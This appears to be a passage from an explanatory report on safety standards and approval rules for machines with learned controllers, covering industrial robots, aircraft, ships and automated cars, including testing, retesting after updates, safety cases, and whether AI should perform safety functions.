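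It also does not cover the risks of moving around, according to a proposal that the British trade association MTA circulated for a new standard on balancing robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, although factories already use them. The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, has reached the committee-draft stage. It will cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces closed to the public. Its published scope does not mention learned controllers, simulation or proof. It also excludes hazards from corrosive or potentially explosive surroundings, so it would not fully cover ANYmal in many parts of a refinery. A separate Part 2, on integration, is still to come. The German standards body DIN lists a European version of Part 1, begun on 9 January 2026.

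A Chinese draft guideline aims for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by*, 2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including mechanical and electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet settle what evidence a manufacturer will need.

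ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the document that deals most directly with learned safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it can only give guidance, but its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 won't replace the performance levels. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

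### Aircraft and ships

Aviation has stricter targets. The usual limit for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion failure-free hours, so regulators already rely on evidence about how a company developed its software. Under a supplement called DO-333, they also accept formal proof in place of some tests of conventional software.

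The European aviation regulator EASA published its first detailed regulatory proposal for learned systems in November 2025. It builds on *learning assurance*, evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the network handles new data. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also studied formal verification of neural networks. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for components that finish learning before they enter service. The European Union's Digital Omnibus requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

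In 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) set a timetable for its code on autonomous ships. A voluntary version was due for adoption in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience, and a mandatory version is due to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code sets goals and leaves the ship's flag state to judge the evidence. A shipbuilder could submit simulated encounters scored by STL formulas, but the flag state would first have to accept thresholds such as the 20-degree turn.

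### How approval of automated cars differs

| Rules | Status | Simulation | Formal proof | Learned safety function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not named | Not named | Allowed, with outside assessment if "self-evolving" |
| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | Not required | Not required | No specific rules |
| TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Guidance published, requirements in preparation | Optional in TR 5469 | Optional in TR 5469 | Allowed |
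| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Committee draft | Not in published scope | Not in published scope | Not in published scope |
| EASA proposal | Published in 2025 | Possible evidence | Possible evidence | Allowed for some uses |
| IMO code | Mandatory version due in 2032 | Up to the flag state | Up to the flag state | Up to the flag state |
| UN rules for automated cars | Apply from January 2027 | Accepted if tools are credible | Not required | Allowed |

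Of these, the car rules give simulation the clearest role. The manufacturer has to show how the car behaves across the traffic scenarios of its operational design domain. An authority can compare two manufacturers' scenario lists because both describe roads.

A factory inspector who receives simulation results for a robot cell has no catalogue of shared scenarios to compare them with, and no agreed test for the simulator. However, a risk assessment can deal with a one-off machine, which such a catalogue can't. Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that robot safety frameworks assume deterministic machines in controlled surroundings. This fits the reliability calculation, but it fits the risk assessment less well, because risk assessments have always had to allow for unpredictable people.

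### Who tests a one-off installation

Unlike a car, a robot arm usually leaves the factory incomplete and goes to an *integrator*, a company that combines it with a gripper, sensors and conveyors for one customer. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machines that work together as a whole count as one machine, and whoever builds and sells the combination is its manufacturer. A factory that builds an installation for its own use has the same duties. The risk assessment must cover dangers that arise only from the combination, such as a conveyor that restarts while the arm is stopped.

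The integrator is therefore responsible for testing the installation, but often has the fewest resources for doing so. It may have no access to the network's internals, no simulation model of the arm and only one installation over which to spread the cost. Adapting Surrealist to ANYmal took three months, even with a ready-made simulation and help from the company's engineers. The maker of an arm sold as *partly completed machinery* must provide assembly instructions, but its listed duties don't include supplying a simulation model. Customers would have to ask for one in the contract, along with measured stopping times and the conditions under which the maker tested the network.

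Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* also leaves unresolved how responsibility for the AI should be split between manufacturers, providers and users. Its café example shows why the manufacturer can't do all the testing. A customer might ask a delivery robot for 100 cups, and whether the robot should refuse depends on the café. The institute plans to evaluate robots in simulations and virtual scenarios.

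### Retesting after a model update

Test hours count only for the software version that was tested, unless the company can argue that later changes don't affect the safety function. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day collects 480,000 hours in a month, so it would take more than six months to reach 3 million. If the company installs a new network every month without such an argument, no version will reach that total.

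The law treats an update differently depending on who makes it and whether the manufacturer planned it. Manufacturers must keep a series of machines in conformity when the design changes. An unplanned change by someone else can be a *substantial modification*, which makes that person the manufacturer of the affected machine. This narrow definition covers only changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk and that also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

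Suppose a factory retrains a robot arm's grasping network and the arm begins to reach over a walkway. If the factory has to add a light curtain and rewire the safety controls, it takes on the manufacturer's duties. It might not take on those duties if a lower speed limit solves the problem, even though the change to the network is the same.

After changing a system, engineers should rerun the tests it failed and then search for new failures from scratch. Rerunning only the old tests can mislead. For example, a simulated ship seemed safer after a change only because its opponents had trained against the old version.

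The formulas also need version control. If someone changes the excavator rule from 12 metres to 10, a failed test can become a pass even though the machine is the same. A useful test record therefore identifies the versions of the network, formula and simulator, along with the scenario and any random seed. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and manufacturers must keep the technical file for at least ten years. The regulation doesn't mention formulas, but an eight-year-old test result is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

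### Tools and the safety case

If a test tool reports a false violation, engineers lose only the time it takes to replay it, but a bug that hides a violation or produces a false proof can lead to a dangerous machine being approved. Such bugs are a realistic concern, since NeuralSAT has given faulty answers. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, tools whose errors could hide or introduce a fault need more justification. Engineers could help provide that justification by running known failures through the tool after each change or by checking its proofs with a second program.

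A simulator needs its own justification, based on comparisons with the real machine. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026) lists a proposed standard on the credibility of computer models for medical devices, which could eventually help people who test pacemakers in simulation. The standards above include no equivalent for robot cells.

A *safety case* brings these pieces together. It is a structured argument that connects each claim about safety to its evidence and assumptions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around one. For an arm with a learned controller and a safety filter, part of it might look like this:

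| Claim | Evidence | Assumption to check | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops within 0.4 seconds | Measurements | No load is heavier than the one tested | Arm maker |
| The filter always leaves room to stop | Formal proof | People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | Filter developer |
| The scanner detects anyone who approaches | Reliability calculation and site tests | Nothing blocks its view | Scanner maker and integrator |
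| The layout adds no further hazard | Hazard analysis, simulated search and site trials | The model matches the finished cell | Integrator |

This arrangement makes gaps easier to find. If the factory later parks a trolley in front of the scanner, the third claim fails, even though the proof in the second is still valid. A weak argument can also go unnoticed in a long safety case, so the case needs a reader who is willing to reject it.

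### Should AI perform safety functions?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but opposes giving it responsibility for safety. The alternative is a conventional safety function that guards the AI-controlled equipment, much as in the Simplex arrangement. This has large practical advantages, because engineers can calculate a scanner's reliability from its parts and don't have to redo the calculation when the neural network changes.

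The objection to excluding AI is that conventional sensors can't recognise every danger. A laser scanner can detect an object 2 metres away, but it can't distinguish a person from a pallet. A forklift can't do its job if it stops for every pallet, so excluding AI here may mean having no automatic protection.

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift driver whose AI-assisted brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They want the law to cover such systems fully and fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" would leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk rules.

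The brake's benefit depends partly on how attentive the driver is. If it stops in time for 90 percent of the people the driver overlooks, and the driver stays as attentive as before, it prevents 90 percent of those collisions. If drivers come to rely on it and overlook people ten times as often, there will be as many collisions as there were without it. Drivers can come to rely on the brake even if the company calls it a convenience and so avoids certifying it.

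Supporters of certification can also point out that 3 million hours of testing aren't always necessary. Suppose a forklift driver overlooks someone once in 1,000 hours. A detector that misses one such person in 1,000 would then allow about one collision per million hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector is at least this reliable would take about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, or 250 hours at five minutes each.

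But the encounters have to be independent and resemble those in the warehouse. TaxiNet would have done much better in tests at 11 am than at 3 pm, when the aircraft's shadow was in the picture. Three thousand encounters under the same lights, with the same few volunteers in the same clothes, could miss a failure that happens every evening. A directed search can help find conditions that cause failures, but engineers then need a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

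The case for a conventional safety function is strong for a robot arm that can stop safely. A learned detector can add protection without counting towards the required reliability. But if a scanner cuts power to a legged robot on a staircase, the robot may fall on the person the scanner was meant to protect, so a safe stop depends on the walking controller. If that controller is a neural network, the company has to produce convincing evidence about the network or keep people off the stairs.
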